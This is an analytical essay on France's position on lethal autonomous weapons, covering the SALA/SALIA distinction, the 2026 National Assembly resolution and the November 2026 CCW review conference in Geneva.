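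If the designers leave out all of these safeguards, the French texts classify the weapon differently. For de Ganay and Gouttefarde, a drone that nobody can switch off is at L5 and is a SALA. By the committee's definitions, it is not a SALA, because it cannot change its own rules, but without safeguards it is not a SALIA either. The committee would presumably have rejected it, since it wrote that the line between the two classes must rest on technical or organisational guarantees. But the committee had no name for such a weapon, and a government that had renounced only SALA could say that the weapon did not break its pledge.

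The test is least helpful when only the drone's surroundings change. Ninety minutes into the mission, refugees drive into the square in farm vehicles. The drone is still within its limits, but the commander's assessment is out of date. The committee expected the operator to have enough information to follow the mission, predict what the system would do next and intervene. This is feasible in a two-hour search of a small area. A week-long search of a province would also have limits in time and space, but the definition does not specify how wide those limits can be before a commander's assessment becomes meaningless.

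### The doctrine since 2024

The ministry set up AMIAD, its agency for defence AI, on 1 May 2024 to gain sovereign control of the technology. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told deputies in January 2025 that the ministry had to prepare for adversaries who might not ask themselves the same ethical questions, according to Theatrum Belli's *Audition du directeur de l'agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD)* (2025). The agency's work includes Pendragon, a robotic combat unit. The committee's rule that one machine may not widen another's mission will matter more for a unit of several machines than for a single drone.

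The founding of AMIAD is part of the background to a further opinion from the Comité d'éthique de la défense, its *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées* of January 2025. It covers military AI in general, including the software that only advises a human, which the committee had excluded from its 2021 opinion. Deputies disagreed about the significance of the 2025 opinion when the foreign affairs committee examined Pribetich's resolution on 15 July 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu, Commission des affaires étrangères* (2026), Pribetich thought it continued the 2021 opinion, notably by restating that humanitarian law governs AI in military operations. Saintoul found it a troubling shift, saying that the ethics committee had first excluded autonomy and now recommended flexibility, with a degree of automation that forces could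 adjust to circumstances.

Saintoul overstated the change, because the 2021 opinion had already allowed commanders to delegate the decision to fire. But he had a point about adjustment. If the tank-hunting drone had two settings, one that required permission before each shot and one that did not, it would be a SALIA in both, and the classification would not show how often a crew would choose the second. Jean-Louis Roumégas, a Green deputy, told the same meeting that French doctrine was not clear enough on weapons of this kind. He wanted researchers, members of parliament and non-governmental organisations to help the military write the doctrine.

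### Can the line hold in a war?

Pribetich himself objected that the criterion was "excessivement formel" (excessively formal) and that states could get around it. He argued that a threshold gives them a reason to build weapons just below it while keeping the ability to cross it quickly, and that in a war they would cross it. He compared this, with reservations, to states that stay just short of a nuclear weapon.

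If anything, the comparison understates the risk, since a state on the nuclear threshold still has to build a bomb, whereas the drone might need only new software. In 2021 the Comité d'éthique de la défense wrote that a weapon which overstepped its specification might, in exceptional cases, bring an operational advantage, and that commanders might then find this acceptable. It therefore wanted guarantees built into the weapon rather than relying on its users' good conduct. It also recommended that commanders be free to change a weapon's mission, but that changing its domain of use require a formal technical and operational process. This requirement would slow a government down but not stop it, because the ministry that wanted the change would also run the process.

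France first bought drones on the understanding that they would carry no weapons, then armed them when it saw how wars were going, according to Theatrum Belli's *Le chef militaire et l'automatisation du combat*. The essay raises the question of how long France will refuse SALA as AI improves. Armed drones differ from SALA because a human crew still decides when to fire, but the precedent shows how quickly a restriction can be dropped once an army thinks it needs the weapon.

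Like de Ganay in 2020, the committee cited very fast missiles and swarms of drones as evidence of this need. Parly had argued similarly at Creil, saying that a hypersonic glider could travel from Dunkirk to Nice in 12 minutes. In July 2026 Charlotte Parmentier-Lecocq, speaking for the centre-right Horizons group, told the foreign affairs committee that partial autonomy under human control brought essential advantages, notably in protecting soldiers. She accepted a ban on fully autonomous weapons but not on all weapons with some autonomy.

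Speed also makes human control harder. Pribetich warned that an operator's approval could become a formality when software has already prepared the decision and nobody can follow how the software reached it. Saintoul gave the example of Lavender and Gospel, programs that the Israeli army has used to propose targets in Gaza. He cited the Israeli researcher Ori Schwarz, who said that officers sometimes approved a strike in twenty seconds. These programs do not fire weapons, so they are neither SALA nor SALIA, and the French distinction does not apply to them. A military could fully respect that distinction and still kill people on a machine's recommendation that nobody had properly checked.

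The ethics committee also recognized this problem in 2021, when it described a "risque de légitimation", in which soldiers trust the machine blindly and lose the ability to question its suggestions. It also warned against treating the human as a last resort who can take over in any situation. This is a serious difficulty for a doctrine that depends on human control. The committee's main remedies were training and better information for the operator.

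When the European affairs committee debated the resolution in June 2026, deputies tried to settle how much human control is enough. Constance Le Grip, from President Macron's party, wanted to replace "effective" control with "appropriate" control, because she thought "effective" required direct and continuous human intervention throughout a mission. Pribetich replied that "effective" control instead requires a person to understand the system and its limits well enough, be able to spot its errors, and have the time, means and authority to change or stop what it does. The committee rejected Le Grip's amendment. Pribetich's version is better because it gives engineers conditions they can check, and an officer with only twenty seconds per target would not meet them.

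Le Grip persuaded the committee to write the distinction between SALA and SALIA into the resolution. Pribetich supported her, saying that SALIA already existed and giving a remotely guided missile as an example. Such a missile probably doesn't fit the ethics committee's definition, because the ethics committee had excluded remotely operated weapons from its opinion. Le Grip had less success with a paragraph against hindering research, for which she cited the January 2025 opinion. Pribetich, a former researcher, replied that research also needed limits, because teams told to develop autonomous systems would end up producing killer robots.

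## France in the international talks, 2019 to 2026

Parly had said at Saclay that an outright ban could not resolve the questions AI raises, and in Geneva French diplomats first worked for common principles rather than a treaty. In November 2019 the members of the CCW, where any state can block a decision, endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons, ten of which dated from August 2018. Under these principles, humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans stay responsible for decisions to use them, and states must operate them within a responsible chain of command. States should also review the legality of new weapons, assess risks while designing them, and protect them from hackers and terrorists. Under the principle added in 2019, the interaction between humans and machines may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life but should ensure that people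 can use the weapon lawfully.

Jordan Guitton, a deputy of the far-right Rassemblement national (RN), later told colleagues that 87 states had supported the principles, including the United States, China and Russia. They could all agree because the principles neither require any state to give up a weapon nor specify how much human control is enough. One of the less-quoted principles is that states should not treat these technologies as if they were human. Parly's Terminator line did so eight months after the experts drafted that principle. Another is that the CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject. France has gone further and treated it as the only suitable place to negotiate.

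### The two-tier approach

France and Germany then developed a more substantive proposal, and in July 2022 Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden joined them in presenting it. It has two tiers: states would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate other lethal weapons with autonomous functions so that people can use them in line with humanitarian law. These tiers correspond roughly to the French distinction between SALA and SALIA.

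Almost everything an army might buy belongs in the second tier, so that tier's rules matter most. Le Grip explained the French view of them in a note to her rejected amendment on "appropriate" control, which Pribetich (2026) reproduces in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des affaires européennes*. She wrote that the degree and timing of control depend on the weapon, the mission and the context, and that control includes work done before launch, such as checking data, evaluating the system, and setting limits in space and time. The stricter this earlier control is, the more autonomy the weapon can have after launch.

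This suits a missile defence system better than a drone on a long search, because the commander's assessment can go out of date while the drone is in flight. A state could also claim that it exercised all the necessary control before launch.

France also changed its position on the legal form of an international agreement. In 2017 it wanted a non-binding declaration, possibly followed by a code of conduct. In 2026 Le Grip said that her group supported the work in the CCW towards a legally binding instrument, and Pribetich listed France with Austria, Belgium, Germany and Spain among the countries that had backed the idea of one.

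| | What to prohibit | Rules for other autonomous weapons | Legal form | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Lethal weapons wholly outside human control, or that nobody could use lawfully | Control appropriate to the weapon and mission | Binding instrument | CCW |
| Austria and other pro-treaty states | Weapons that nobody could use lawfully or under meaningful human control | Binding limits and duties of control | Treaty | CCW, with the UN General Assembly as another route |
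| Campaigners | The same, plus weapons that target people | Binding duties to keep meaningful human control | Treaty | Any forum that can produce one |
| United States | Nothing beyond existing law | National policies and good practice | Non-binding | CCW |
| Russia | Nothing beyond existing law | Each state's own measures | No new treaty | CCW |

France and Austria both want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest, so their positions are closer than the word "ban" suggests, but they differ on how much to prohibit. A strict reading of the French first tier would not prohibit a weapon whose operator has only seconds to approve each target, but a test of *meaningful* control might well do so. Campaigners would go further and prohibit any weapon that identifies and attacks people, even if it does so accurately.

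According to *Les USA vont s'opposer à l'adoption d'un traité international juridiquement contraignant* (2026), an article on a French technology site, Washington argued that a binding treaty would leave autonomous weapons to adversaries who ignored it. This objection can be raised against any arms treaty, but it carries more weight here than for landmines or cluster bombs, because the difference between a permitted drone and a prohibited one may lie in its software, which inspectors cannot count or photograph from a satellite.

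### New York and Paris

States that wanted a treaty also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. Austria led the first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023. France voted for it, as did 151 other states, including the United States. Russia was one of four states that voted against it. Further resolutions followed in 2024 and 2025.

In Resolution 80/57 of 1 December 2025, the United Nations General Assembly asked the parties to the CCW to finish the elements of an instrument that their experts were drafting, with a view to future negotiations. The United States and Russia voted against this resolution. Such resolutions are not binding, but they show how few states openly oppose new rules. The 2025 text left the drafting in Geneva, where France wanted it.

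France also sought support outside the UN. On 11 February 2025, during the AI summit that Macron hosted in Paris, 27 states signed the Paris Declaration on keeping human control over weapons that use AI. Pribetich told the foreign affairs committee that the signatories had pledged not to use lethal weapons that operate outside all human control and a responsible chain of command, and had reaffirmed that human responsibility and accountability can never pass to machines (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 80*, 2026).

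Other governments had come to share Parly's promise, which France had not achieved in 2019. But the 27 states made up only about a fifth of the CCW's membership. As Pribetich described it, the commitment also had the same two limits as Parly's, because it applied only to use and only to weapons outside *all* control.

### The parliamentary resolution of 2026

On 5 May 2026 Pribetich, his fellow Socialist Anna Pic and their group tabled a resolution supporting a binding treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate others. The expert group's mandate was due to expire that year, and the CCW's review conference in November would decide what came next. Before reporting on the resolution, Pribetich heard from lawyers from the armed forces ministry and the French Red Cross, a diplomat who had represented France in the talks, and Pierre Fossier, scientific director of the arms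 company Thales. Fossier told him that building a crude autonomous weapon requires limited resources.

The European affairs committee adopted an amended text on 17 June. In it, deputies invited the French government and the other CCW parties to promote the opening of negotiations in November, using the "rolling text", a draft the expert group had been revising since 2024. They asked France to support any initiative in the UN Security Council to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons, and called for a conference of like-minded states to declare their intention to negotiate. They also requested a "public and transparent" clarification of France's position, which the ethics committee had supposedly clarified five years earlier.

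The committee was less willing to involve the European Union. Le Grip persuaded it to delete an appeal to the European institutions and a request that the government put the subject on their agenda. She argued that the EU treaties did not give those institutions the necessary powers. Saintoul observed that Macron's party, normally keen on European defence, had won with votes from the far right. He added that EU governments already take common positions on arms embargoes.

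IRIS (2024), a French think tank, supports part of each argument. It says the EU has no formal powers over military AI but can influence it indirectly through its defence industrial policy. Le Grip's legal objection seems too broad, because a common negotiating position would not have required the EU to regulate weapons. The June title still called for a common European position, although the operative paragraphs no longer asked anyone to draw one up.

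#### Why "lethal" went into the title

The resolution's original title referred to "autonomous weapons systems", without the word "lethal". In June Le Grip proposed a title that included the word, but she withdrew her proposal after Pribetich defended his own title. In July Pribetich himself proposed adding "lethal" and told the foreign affairs committee that he did not know why it had disappeared.

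Pribetich (2026) argued in *Amendement n° AE20* that the broader phrase might cover non-lethal or support equipment that performs minor functions, such as gathering information, navigation or maintenance. The international talks did not concern such equipment, so he saw no point in including it in a treaty. Michel Guiniot, who spoke for an identical RN amendment, wanted to protect machines that collect data or support troops in hostile territory after cutting their link with the command. He said the change would help French industry as well as diplomacy.

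The amendment matched the resolution to the CCW's mandate, which has always been about "lethal" autonomous weapons. It was hardly necessary to protect support equipment, because an unarmed reconnaissance or maintenance robot is not a weapons system. But the word "lethal" could exclude real weapons. A state might argue that a drone designed to destroy radars is not lethal, even though the radar's crew may be beside it, or that the rules do not apply to a weapon meant only to injure.

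#### How the parties argued

No party defended machines that decide by themselves to kill. Guiniot said the RN was simply defending France's line, which he described as opposition since 2019 to the *development* of autonomous lethal weapons, though Parly had promised less than that. His only regret was that the text would dilute a French position in a European doctrine. Laurent Mazaury, of the centrist LIOT group, called the resolution a cry of alarm. He said that when people asked why France should ban what others would keep, he would ask them what the point of existing was, if not to defend what we believe in.

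Vincent Ledoux, from Macron's party, said that about twenty states, including Austria and Mexico, wanted an immediate ban, while the United States thought existing law was sufficient. He placed France, Germany, Britain and Japan between these positions, and said that Russia and China alternated between obstruction and abstention. He argued that an ambitious treaty might therefore attract only states that were already convinced and put them at a disadvantage. He asked how France and the EU could win over the great powers.

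Pribetich did not really answer, replying that deputies were not negotiators, that the Assemblée should say what it wanted, and that French diplomats could use its opinion. He was more specific about the urgency. Two days earlier Helsing, a company founded in 2021 that makes military AI software and the HX-2 drone, had raised €1.6 billion, and he feared that hesitation would lead to a weak agreement.

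On 15 July the foreign affairs committee adopted the resolution with every vote cast in favour, though the official record lists only twelve members as present. The deputies had updated the resolution to cite the 5 June 2026 version of the rolling text and added a reference to the Paris Declaration. The full Assemblée could debate the resolution if a request came within fifteen clear days of publication. Otherwise it would count as finally adopted without a debate. In either case it would be an opinion addressed to the government, which could ignore it.

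On 10 November, just before the conference, France's national human rights commission, the CNCDH (2026), issued a declaration urging France to work for negotiations on an additional CCW protocol and recommending what the protocol should contain. The commission referred to "autonomous weapons systems", without the word that the deputies had added in July, but it too wanted France to seek the agreement within the CCW.

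### Should France look beyond the CCW?

The deputies disagreed most sharply over where to negotiate. Le Grip called the CCW the only competent and relevant forum. Its members include the United States, Russia and China, and they can add a protocol to the existing convention without creating a new structure. Like the foreign ministry in January 2019, she argued that a treaty without the main builders of autonomous weapons would achieve little. In the debate she called a separate conference an unidentified diplomatic and legal object, and she feared it would scatter diplomatic effort and weaken the expert group.

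Saintoul called France's position hypocritical. He said France could insist on negotiating in the CCW and blame someone else for the failure, because everyone knew Russia would refuse any progress there. He wanted willing states to negotiate elsewhere and to discuss openly whether countries that stayed outside a treaty would gain a decisive military advantage. He said this procedure would not be unusual, since the UN secretary-general already supported negotiations under UN auspices and Austria had gathered dozens of countries in Vienna in April 2024.

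Pribetich took a position between the two. He said the CCW had done remarkable work on definitions but had shown over thirteen years that it could not reach the unanimity needed to open negotiations. He wanted France to stay in the CCW while a coalition of the willing went ahead in parallel. Le Grip tried to delete his call for a conference, but the European affairs committee kept it.

Earlier treaties support his position. States negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the CCW, after talks there had failed to produce either ban. France joined both treaties, but the United States and Russia joined neither, which supports Le Grip's point about membership. Pribetich, like the campaigners in 2018, argued that a treaty can influence even countries that have not signed it. The Security Council, which the resolution also mentions, is much less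 promising, because Russia and the United States have vetoes there too.

Le Grip's case depends on the CCW eventually producing an agreement. If it does not, France gains little from the great powers' participation. A parallel process would also give Russia and the United States a reason to compromise, since they could no longer prevent a treaty by refusing one in Geneva.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

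In September 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres repeated that states should never entrust life-and-death decisions to machines, according to *« Robots tueurs »* (2026), an editorial from Ifri, the French institute of international relations. On 12 November, Human Rights Watch warned in *Un traité mondial est nécessaire pour combattre la menace des armes autonomes* (2026) that without decisive action, civilians would be dangerously exposed to fast-changing military technology. The CCW's 128 parties met for their seventh review conference four days later.

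The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reported that a clear majority supported it early in the week and that a dozen states even backed a one-year deadline. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quoted a Swissinfo report that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. In July, Ledoux had counted only about twenty that wanted an immediate ban. The gap is partly because a state can support negotiations before deciding what it wants to prohibit.

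Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. One suggestion was to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", the verbs in the expert group's existing mandate, so states would have agreed only to continue as before. Under another draft, the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". This suited the American view that humanitarian law was already sufficient.

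On Friday afternoon a compromise text called for a "framework protocol", a term that, by Løvold's account, nobody seemed to understand. The majority then gave way in steps, and the protocol became first an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol" and then one containing binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning the text included a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Both phrases had been removed by half past three.

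The states finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have until 2028 to prepare it, and Loupia (2026) pointed out in *La Russie bloque à Genève la voie à un traité* that its rules may turn out to be optional. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, welcomed the agreement as a significant step forward. The international campaign Stop Killer Robots called the result disappointing. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people would now have to go elsewhere.

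There was some progress, because the experts must now draft an instrument, whereas their previous task was to formulate *elements* of one. But the Swiss assessment is too generous. The main obstacle was whether Russia and the United States would accept binding rules, not the drafting, since a rolling text already existed. Both countries can still refuse in 2028.

The outcome was awkward for France, which had entered the conference year defending a binding instrument, agreed within the CCW, that would prohibit some weapons and regulate others. The new mandate keeps the work in the CCW but does not make the instrument binding. It also lacks the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", which Russia had removed and which roughly described the two tiers France wanted. French diplomats can still propose both tiers in the drafting, but they will need Russia's consent.
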